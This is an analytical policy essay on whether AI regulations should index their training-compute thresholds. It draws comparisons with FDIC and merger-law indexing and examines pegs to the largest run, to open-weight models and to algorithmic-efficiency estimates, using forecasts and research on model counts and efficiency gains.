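The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks, decided in November 2025 to index some of its thresholds, including the asset levels above which a bank must meet certain audit requirements. The FDIC first raised many of the thresholds to make up for past inflation, then tied them to a consumer price index for urban wage earners and clerical workers. It will adjust them every two years, or after one year if prices have risen more than 8 percent since the last adjustment.

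The FDIC uses a price index, which corrects only for inflation, so a bank that grows in real terms can still cross the threshold. Congress tied the merger threshold to GNP, which also includes real economic growth, so that threshold rises faster. The merger rules use both measures. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, the deal sizes that separate one fee level from the next rose by 17 percent with GNP, while the fees themselves rose by only about 9 percent with consumer prices.

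The 8 percent trigger is useful when it is hard to predict how fast a quantity will change, because it avoids needless adjustments when change is slow and long delays when it is rapid. It would need very different settings for AI, because at 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest training runs grow by 8 percent in under three weeks.

### Would training compute make a good index?

Both indexes rest on official statistics from agencies with no stake in the outcome. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, part of the Commerce Department, publishes GNP on a regular schedule and neither reviews mergers nor buys companies. Outsiders such as GAO, Congress's audit office, check its work. GAO's *The Bureau of Economic Analysis Should Lead Efforts To Improve GNP Estimates* (1982) examined decades of revisions and found "an overall commendable record", along with things to improve.

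No agency measures training compute the way the Bureau of Economic Analysis measures the economy. The public figures come from developers' announcements, which are often vague, and from outside estimates such as Greenblatt's for Mythos. The people who know the actual numbers work for the companies the law regulates. McCandlish made his statement about Anthropic's training compute during a public argument over a threshold that the company itself had proposed. This doesn't make the statement false, but a drafter wouldn't want to base an index on statements like it.

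Governments could fix some of this. The European Commission already receives notifications about models above 10^25 FLOP, and a law could require developers to report their totals in a standard way and let auditors compare them with records of chip use. The law would also have to define which computation counts. Such a statistic seems feasible only in the technical sense, and it would still need a few years of data before anyone could judge its reliability.

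The speed of compute growth is a bigger obstacle to indexing. The merger threshold has grown by about 4.6 percent a year, measured from its base year, and took 22 years of economic growth to rise 2.7-fold. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest training runs grow that much in about eight months. The FTC's adjusted figure uses data up to 30 September, takes effect in mid-February and lasts until the following February, when the data are more than 16 months old. GNP typically grows by about 6 percent in that time, which hardly matters, but the largest training runs would grow nearly eightfold.

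No company can raise GNP enough to benefit from a higher merger threshold. To raise that threshold by one $100,000 step, a company would have to add about $23 billion to national output. By contrast, a handful of developers carry out all the largest AI training runs. If the compute threshold were set at a tenth of the largest run, a company that doubled the record would double the threshold for itself and everyone else.

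Congress avoided this problem by tying the merger threshold to the size of the whole economy rather than to the size of mergers, the activity it was regulating. A compute threshold pegged to the frontier is like a merger threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest merger so far. Under that rule, one giant deal could exempt many ordinary ones from notification.

GNP also has a stable link to the purpose of the merger law. In 2005 the FTC described $50 million as an appropriate measure of whether a foreign acquisition had enough impact on US commerce to be worth reporting. As the economy grows, a deal of a given size makes up less of that commerce, so the formula keeps the threshold at about $4.40 for every $1 million of GNP. The link is loose, since a small merger can still create a monopoly in a small market, but it is about as loose now as in 2005. By contrast, the link between compute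 and dangerous capability changes whenever developers find better methods.

### An operation does not inflate

The more basic problem with the comparison to inflation is that a floating-point operation, unlike a dollar, is the same in every year. If prices double, a company that sold for $50 million will sell for $100 million without having changed, so doubling the threshold keeps the law's coverage the same. When the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, developers are doing ten times as much computation. Raising the threshold tenfold in response would exempt models that the law used to cover.

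Algorithmic efficiency resembles inflation in that it changes how much capability an operation yields, much as inflation changes what a dollar buys. But a dollar threshold has to rise to keep its real value because a dollar buys less each year, whereas a compute threshold meant to hold capability constant has to fall because an operation yields more each year. If a drafter copies the merger formula and replaces GNP with the size of the largest training run, the threshold will therefore rise as training runs grow, even though the reasoning behind inflation adjustment supports lowering it.

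Supporters of a rising compute threshold can fairly reply that Congress tied the merger threshold to GNP, so it rises with real growth as well as inflation. Some deals that would once have needed a filing no longer do, even after adjusting for higher prices. This is a precedent for a threshold that depends on how large something is relative to everything else, but it is a good precedent for AI only if a model's danger also depends on its relative size. That may be partly true, for example if newer models help defenders withstand attacks by older ones, but it needs separate evidence that the merger record can't provide.

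The merger formula suits the dollar amounts in AI laws much better than the compute thresholds. California's revenue test is set at $500 million, and inflation erodes the value of that amount. Official statistics for adjusting it already exist, and no AI developer can do much to influence them. If the state had tied the test to GNP, and GNP kept growing at 4.6 percent a year, the threshold would reach about $780 million after ten years. A consumer price index would raise it more slowly and would be better if legislators want to keep exempting companies of the same real size.

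## Pegging the threshold to the largest training runs

A drafter who wants the compute threshold to follow the frontier can keep the structure of the merger formula and put the size of the largest training run in place of GNP:

new threshold = largest training run to date ÷ a fixed factor

The threshold equals the compute used in the largest training run divided by a chosen factor. With a factor of ten, the law covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. A regulator recalculates the threshold at set intervals, such as once a year.

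Suppose the threshold is set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. The next year, a developer finishes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. Models between the two thresholds are no longer covered, though none of them has become safer. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, for example, goes from twice the threshold to half of it.

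When the threshold rises, the drafter has to specify what happens to existing models that fall between the old and new values. If the current threshold applies to all models, the developers of these models can immediately stop reporting incidents, even though people are still using them. If each model instead keeps the status it had when it was trained, its developer's duties continue, but a rival who trains an equally large model a month later has none. The second rule seems safer because it keeps the duties in place for models that are already in wide use.

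The interval between updates also matters. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the regulator recalculates annually, a threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run will be about a forty-fifth of the largest run at that point just before the next update. Quarterly updates would keep it above roughly a fifteenth.

### A forecast of how many models each threshold covers

The best argument for the peg is that it should give a regulator a fairly steady workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed and pegged thresholds would cover up to 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which had compute estimates for about 450 of them. A model counts as notable if, for example, it has more than a million monthly users, cost more than $1 million to train or set a record on a recognised test. They fitted the forecast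 to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because new models tend to enter the database some months late.

They began with the total amount of compute used for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages 6.3-fold growth in the historical data and 3.4-fold growth in a separate forecast of chip supply and spending. They gave three times as much weight to the forecast and acknowledged that this weighting was subjective. They then assumed that 40 percent of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, would go to training models that developers release, with the rest going to running models and to research.

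Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models in each order of magnitude of size together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the order below. Models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest therefore got about 90 percent of the training compute, those in the next order of magnitude got 9 percent, and so on. They also assumed that the largest run used between 5 and 50 percent of the year's training compute. A simulation then drew models at random in each size class until they used up its share. They ran it 1,000 times and reported the median and the range containing 90 percent of the results.

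The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval: 103 to 306) and 81 will exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). With a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run, the median forecast is only 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of 7 to 35 for 2028.

These figures exaggerate the difference between fixed and pegged thresholds, because the counts for fixed thresholds are cumulative and those for the peg are yearly. Subtracting each year's cumulative median from the next gives an approximate like-for-like comparison:

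| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

In 2028, about 48 new models pass the EU's threshold, compared with 15 under the peg, so the difference is threefold rather than the elevenfold gap between 165 and 15. The American threshold of 10^26 covers fewer new models than the peg in 2025 and about as many in 2026, so a regulator using 10^26 would save little work by switching to a peg before 2027.

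Kumar and Manning's forecast depends on its assumptions. If training takes 70 to 90 percent of all compute, the median forecast for 2028 rises from 165 to 221 models above the 10^25 threshold. The main forecast also assumes that the largest run's share is more likely to be small. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 50 percent, the median drops to 137. The medians are probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because small models often don't qualify as notable. But some of the models counted will be available only in countries such as China, where neither EU nor US rules would apply to them.

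### How far to trust the steady count

Kumar and Manning tested the method by running it for 2020 to 2023. All 24 observed counts they checked fell inside its 90 percent intervals. At the end of 2023, for instance, the database held four models above 10^25, and the method's median was also four. They call these results considerable evidence that the intervals for later years will hold too. The evidence is weaker than that, because the data used to fit the method included those years. Some intervals are also so wide that a count would be unlikely to fall outside them. For 2021, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 5 to 34.

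The observed counts under the peg varied more than forecast. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

Much of the forecast's steadiness comes from the method itself. Models in the top order of magnitude share about 90 percent of the year's training compute, and a typical one is about a third as large as the largest. Their number is therefore roughly

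0.9 ÷ (0.32 × the largest run's share of training compute)

Total compute cancels out, so the count stays the same as the industry grows, provided the largest run's share of total compute stays constant. At a share of 16 percent, the middle of the assumed range, the formula gives 18 models, close to the 14 to 16 in the simulation. It gives 56 models at a share of 5 percent and fewer than six at 50 percent. The peg therefore keeps the workload steady only if the industry stays about as concentrated as it is now, and in the database the share has moved between 10 and 46 percent since 2020.

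A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and gave a less certain forecast of how many models would be near the frontier. It projected 11 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030, with 3 in its cautious scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. Epoch AI considers the historical trend behind the projection of 11 weak.

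The two forecasts agree more closely on fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, and Epoch's is around 30. Both used the same database, though, so neither independently confirms the other.

Actual counts offer only a limited check on the forecasts. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 leaves out another 22 that Epoch thought were probably below that figure but could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is about what they implied for mid-2025. But Epoch had already counted 30 when Kumar and Manning published, so this hardly tests their forecast. The count above 10^26 may well be below both forecasts, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute than that.

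### Nobody outside the companies knows the largest run

The formula requires an accurate figure for the compute used in the largest training run. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic's Mythos is twice that. If the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run, it is 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the first figure and 10^26 on the second, and the duties of developers whose training runs fall between those thresholds depend on which figure is right.

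Estimates for most other large models are no more certain. Epoch rates its figures as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and gives no figure for eight. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch often estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they also improve their scores by computing more when they answer. Researchers can tolerate errors of this size, but a company needs a more accurate figure to know whether it is breaking the law. A peg would therefore need audited reports from developers.

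The drafter must also decide whether to count unreleased models. Epoch's database omits models that developers have never revealed, and it lists others only after a delay. A law that did the same would set a lower threshold than the true frontier implies and so cover more models, which is a tolerable error for a safety law. Counting unreleased models would track the frontier more closely but expose a trade secret. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and the regulator announces 2 × 10^26, everyone can work out that somebody has finished a run of 2 × 10^27. The regulator could obscure the run's exact size by rounding the threshold to the nearest 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten.

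### One company can move the threshold

A single training run can move a pegged threshold a long way. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest model on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, at the regulator's next update. Of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure, 19 lie between those two thresholds and would no longer have been covered. They include OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

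The company with the largest run doesn't necessarily have the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run partly allows for such differences. That threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and would still cover Claude Opus 4, which Epoch tentatively puts at 1.5 × 10^26, whereas a threshold at a third of the largest run, about 1.7 × 10^26, would miss it.

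Deliberately manipulating the threshold is possible but expensive. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 2 × 10^27 would cost about $1.4 billion, and perhaps half that now. The company would still have to meet the law's duties for the new model. The higher threshold would relieve its smaller models of those duties, but it would do the same for all its competitors' smaller models.

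A developer could inflate the record more cheaply if the law counts operations regardless of precision, as California's does by counting integer and floating-point operations alike. Epoch lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore record up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time.

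Grok 3 itself was an ordinary commercial project, and nobody built it to move a threshold.

### When the largest runs stop growing

Because the formula uses the largest run to date, the threshold stops moving when nobody sets a new record. As rivals catch up, more models come within a factor of ten of that record. Something like this happened in 2024, when the largest new model in the database, GPT-4o, was smaller than Gemini 1.0 Ultra from the year before. For that year, Kumar and Manning's simulation puts 31 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, about twice as many as in any later year. A regulator staffed for 15 models would have had far too few people.

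Growth could slow again for reasons unrelated to safety. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If the other sources of growth continued at the same pace, annual growth would fall from 4.5-fold to about 2.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips or spreading a run over several sites.

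If the largest training runs stop growing, a threshold pegged to them stops moving and becomes outdated in the same way as a fixed threshold. If the largest runs stayed at 2 × 10^27 FLOP while efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would stay at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and after two years a developer could match the capability it originally represented with a ninth of the compute.

### Which operations count

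Disputes about what compute to count sometimes matter less under a pegged threshold than under a fixed one. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 50 percent to every developer's total. Counting it raises the record and every other model's total by the same proportion, so the law covers the same models as before. With a fixed threshold, counting it would bring more models under the law.

This works only if developers divide their compute between training stages in similar proportions. Suppose the record holder uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, while a rival uses 8 × 10^25 for pre-training and almost nothing afterwards. If the law counts only pre-training, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the rival is covered. If it counts all training compute, the threshold is 10^26 and the rival is exempt.

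The most detailed official counting rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced models abroad. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule counted pre-training and all later training, but not the work of collecting and selecting data. It also gave a worked example for a simple model. Each piece of training data takes two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to correct the weights, so the total is

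6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

By this formula, a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

BIS also covered models trained on the output of other models. If more than 10 percent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. For example, a small model might be trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, largely on unpublished data that took 10^25 operations to generate. If the data came from a model with unpublished weights that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the small model's official total would be 2.4 × 10^26, eight times the operations used in its own training.

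Counting inherited operations closes a gap in a fixed threshold, because a developer can no longer hide a capable model by deriving it from a larger one. It is riskier when the threshold is pegged to the largest training run, because a new model that learned from the current record holder would inherit its whole total and could set a new record with a modest amount of training of its own. The regulator could avoid this by excluding inherited operations from the record but still counting them when it compares models with the record.

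### The third-largest run, a percentile or an average

Tying the threshold to the third-largest run would stop a single company from moving it. Before Grok 3, the third-largest run on Epoch's list took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of that would have been 3.8 × 10^24. Grok 3 pushed Gemini 1.0 Ultra into second place but left the third-largest figure unchanged, so the threshold wouldn't have moved. It would have risen only when other developers trained larger models too, which is better evidence that the frontier has moved.

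The rule should count companies rather than models. If Grok 4 is added to Epoch's list, xAI has two of the top three runs, and the third-largest run is Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. When companies are ranked by their largest run, the third is OpenAI, whose largest run with an estimate is GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Counting models would therefore let one company with two very large runs more than double the threshold. Counting companies requires accurate figures from at least three developers, and the law would need to treat affiliated companies as one.

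In its research, Epoch AI similarly defines a frontier model as one that was among the five largest by training compute when it came out. If a law used this definition, a developer's duties would depend on how many competitors had already finished larger runs, which the developer might not know when it started training.

A percentile threshold would cover a fixed share of models, such as the largest 10 percent. It responds little to one giant run, but it depends heavily on which models the regulator includes. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which it considered 156 notable. The top 10 percent is 32 models on the longer list and about 16 on the shorter one. If developers publish hundreds more small models, the top 10 percent includes more models and the threshold falls, even if nothing has changed at the frontier. A regulator would need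 a complete census of models, which is much harder to compile than a list of the few largest.

Averaging the record over several years delays a jump in the threshold but doesn't prevent it. By Epoch's public estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record at the end of 2023 and 2024 with 5 × 10^25, and Grok 4 held it at the end of 2025 with about 5 × 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the latest record would be 5 × 10^25. A tenth of the ordinary average of the three figures would be 2 × 10^25, because the largest figure dominates that average, and a tenth of their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) would be 1.1 × 10^25. If the record then stood for two more years, the threshold would reach 5 × 10^25 under either average, so averaging mainly gives officials time to notice that something odd has happened.

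Pegging the threshold to the third-largest company's run looks like the most practical of these remedies. It uses few numbers and would have handled Grok 3 well. But the objection remains that a model does not become safer just because three companies, instead of one, have built larger ones.

### A peg to the best open-weight model

The AI diffusion rule used a different peg, the most powerful open-weight model, which partly answers that objection. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one for free.

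To turn this into a compute figure, officials had to find the most advanced open-weight model, judged by a combination of widely used tests. They then had to estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt from the licence requirement, so an estimate of 3 × 10^26 would have exempted a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. When BIS issued the rule in January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption did not yet raise the threshold.

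A wasteful run could not have raised this threshold much, because the estimate depended on what the open-weight model could do, not on how much compute its developer had used. But officials had to use judgment to make the estimate. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or could ask BIS to classify a model. A developer could also have inflated the threshold by training an open-weight model to do well on the chosen tests.

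BIS also specified that the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. If better methods later cut the compute needed to match the open-weight model from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations, the exemption would have stayed at 3 × 10^26. A closed model trained with those methods on 2 × 10^26 operations could then have been well ahead of any open-weight model and still have needed no licence, contrary to the rule's own logic.

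The peg never operated. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the formal steps to repeal it. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the department has since repealed the rule. The repeal seems to be part of the export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this export rule restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips.

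The reasoning behind this peg suits export controls better than safety laws. Once a powerful model is free to download, restricting exports of a weaker one achieves little, so there is reason to raise the threshold. A state law that requires developers to report accidents and manage catastrophic risks has a different purpose. A closed model can still malfunction, or help a customer do harm, when a better open-weight model exists. Publishing a powerful open-weight model may also increase the danger to the public, so it would be a strange reason to release other developers from their duties.

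## Pegging the threshold to algorithmic efficiency or training cost

A legislature that wants the threshold to follow a fixed level of capability can instead divide the starting threshold by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which keeps effective compute at the threshold constant. If the compute needed for a given capability halves at a steady pace, the formula becomes

new threshold = starting threshold ÷ 2^(months since the base year ÷ halving time in months)

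With a halving time of eight months, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls to 5 × 10^25 after eight months and to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years.

### Effective compute as a legal measure

A law could instead have each developer calculate its model's effective compute and compare it with a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against this in 2024, for the time being. Effective compute is always relative to some measure of performance, and researchers haven't agreed on which one to use. Loss, the model's error in predicting text, changes smoothly with compute but is a poor indicator of danger. Tests of practical skills are better indicators, but scores can jump suddenly. The result also depends on whether testers examine the model before or after refinement and on how they word the questions.

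A developer can't know a model's effective compute until training is over, which removes the main advantage of a compute threshold. A regulator who wants to check the figure may also have to learn the company's secret methods. Heim and Koessler still find effective compute promising and think a standard measure of it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Until then, they would leave its use to companies' internal safety policies.

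An index avoids some of these problems. Developers still count ordinary operations, which they can do in advance, and an agency lowers the threshold using one efficiency estimate for the whole industry. But one estimate can't fit every company. Suppose methods have become eight times as efficient on average, 16 times at the leading company and four times at a weaker rival. The threshold falls from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The leader can train a model with 10^25 FLOP and stay exempt, although base-year methods would have needed 1.6 × 10^26 to match it. The rival's model, trained with 2 × 10^25, is covered, although base-year methods would have needed only 8 × 10^25. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which suggests that such differences are real.

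### Estimating the gain from older models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a much-used collection of English text. For each model they needed its size, the amount of training data, its publication date and its loss. They started from a scaling law, which in its simplest form is

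loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. To represent better methods, they let N and D count for more each year, as if every model were larger and had seen more text than it really had. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the growth rates of "effective" N and D gives the growth rate of effective compute.

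Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They round this to 8 months and an interval of 5 to 14. If a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls in line with the compute needed, after two years it is 1.25 × 10^25 with an 8-month halving time, 3.6 × 10^24 with 5 months and 3.0 × 10^25 with 14 months. Statistical uncertainty alone therefore makes the highest result more than eight times the lowest, or almost thirteen times with the unrounded interval.

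Even this understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the equation has the right form. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the ten that predicted best gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a later recalculation with updated data, which put the gain between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. At those rates, the threshold after two years could be as high as 4.4 × 10^25 or as low as 2.4 × 10^22.

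The 2024 method also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated rate much too high or much too low. Writing in the Epoch AI article, a researcher who worked on the original study calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses tests of ability instead of loss. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper combines 38 of them into a single scale covering 179 models. To estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, it compares models of different sizes within families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained using the same methods. It attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods.

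Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year. It rests on three families of four models each, which separately gave fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold gains. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The team found the twentyfold result suspicious but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each score on a combined index of ten tests, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The median line for 2023 to 2025 shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines shows it falling 57-fold. Taking other research into account, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

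Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Research on progress at the frontier measures how much improved methods help the leading developers go beyond what anyone has done. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, within one set of models, the least compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell rapidly, while scores at the frontier rose mainly because the top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

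A threshold meant to hold capability constant needs to follow the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This is also the rate that depends most on individual models. Scher's trend line for the compute needed to reach one score falls 30,000-fold a year. It begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. The line is that steep because xAI used a lot of compute, not because algorithms improved that much in a week.

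To check how much such cases matter, Scher left out Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and didn't change the median. Errors in the data had a larger effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models. If an agency calculated a legal threshold this way, a couple of similar errors could bring dozens of developers under the law or release them from it.

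Comparisons of individual models don't settle the rate either. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on tests than the company's Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. It came out 7.5 months later, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But Epoch AI gets a gain of only twofold to fivefold a year by comparing OpenAI's GPT-3 with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and scored far higher on a general knowledge test.

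There is a respectable case that algorithmic efficiency improves three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. However, one of the three is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is a study of prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price research measures the fall in the price of reaching a fixed test score, removes about 1.3-fold a year for cheaper hardware, and attributes the remaining threefold gain to algorithms. Those are prices for running a model, so they don't directly show how much compute training takes.

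The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's article gives a guess of tenfold including later refinement, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and notes that the guess might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". Tenfold seems a reasonable central guess for catch-up, but nobody could defend it in court as a measurement.

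### Gains that depend on scale

So far, the formula has used one number for the efficiency gain in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reason to doubt that such a number exists. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. All the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of less than 10, even including the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

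This seems to be because some improvements raise efficiency more in larger runs. The Transformer replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. According to Epoch AI's account of these experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the much larger runs of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent of the gain. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so the total depends on extrapolating the results by several orders of magnitude.

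If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an index needs a reference model as well as a rate. They consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the model to process each piece of text. These models become about 63 percent more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the yearly gain over the Transformer is zero. Over two years, an index based on the LSTM comparison would lower a 10^26 threshold to 3.8 × 10^25, and one based on the Transformer comparison would leave it unchanged.

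The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. Researchers estimate much of this gain from models near the frontier, but a threshold that holds capability constant falls further behind the frontier every year. If larger runs gain more, the estimate overstates how much a developer near the threshold can cut its compute, and the threshold falls too fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case. The usual model multiplies training compute by algorithm quality, so doubling the quality halves the compute needed. In the alternative model, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. Beyond that limit, further improvements wouldn't reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and the threshold should stop falling.

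The choice of test can matter as much as the reference model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A threshold indexed to those four tests would barely have changed, while one indexed to mathematics would have fallen repeatedly.

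### What the index leaves out

An efficiency index can also miss ways of getting more capability from less training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate because most of the reduction comes from compute already used to train the teacher. Scher thinks leaving them out is a mistake when measuring catch-up, since developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can.

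There are good arguments both for and against counting distillation as an efficiency gain when setting a legal threshold. Excluding it keeps the threshold too high to cover distilled models, but counting it lowers the threshold for all developers, even those who have no suitable teacher model and must train from scratch. The law could avoid this choice by covering distilled models separately, as New York's first version did. This would also address a loophole in the EU. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a large teacher model, never offer it in Europe, and sell only a student model that falls below 10^25 FLOP.

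The 2024 estimate doesn't cover refinement after pre-training, which causes a different problem because its gains come in jumps. Researchers put the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. If that applied generally, a regulator holding capability constant would have had to cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 almost at once. A threshold that halved every 8 months would have taken more than two years to fall that far. Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for gains from refinement because developers publish so little about the compute they spend on it. Anthropic once informally estimated threefold a year but didn't explain how it got that figure.

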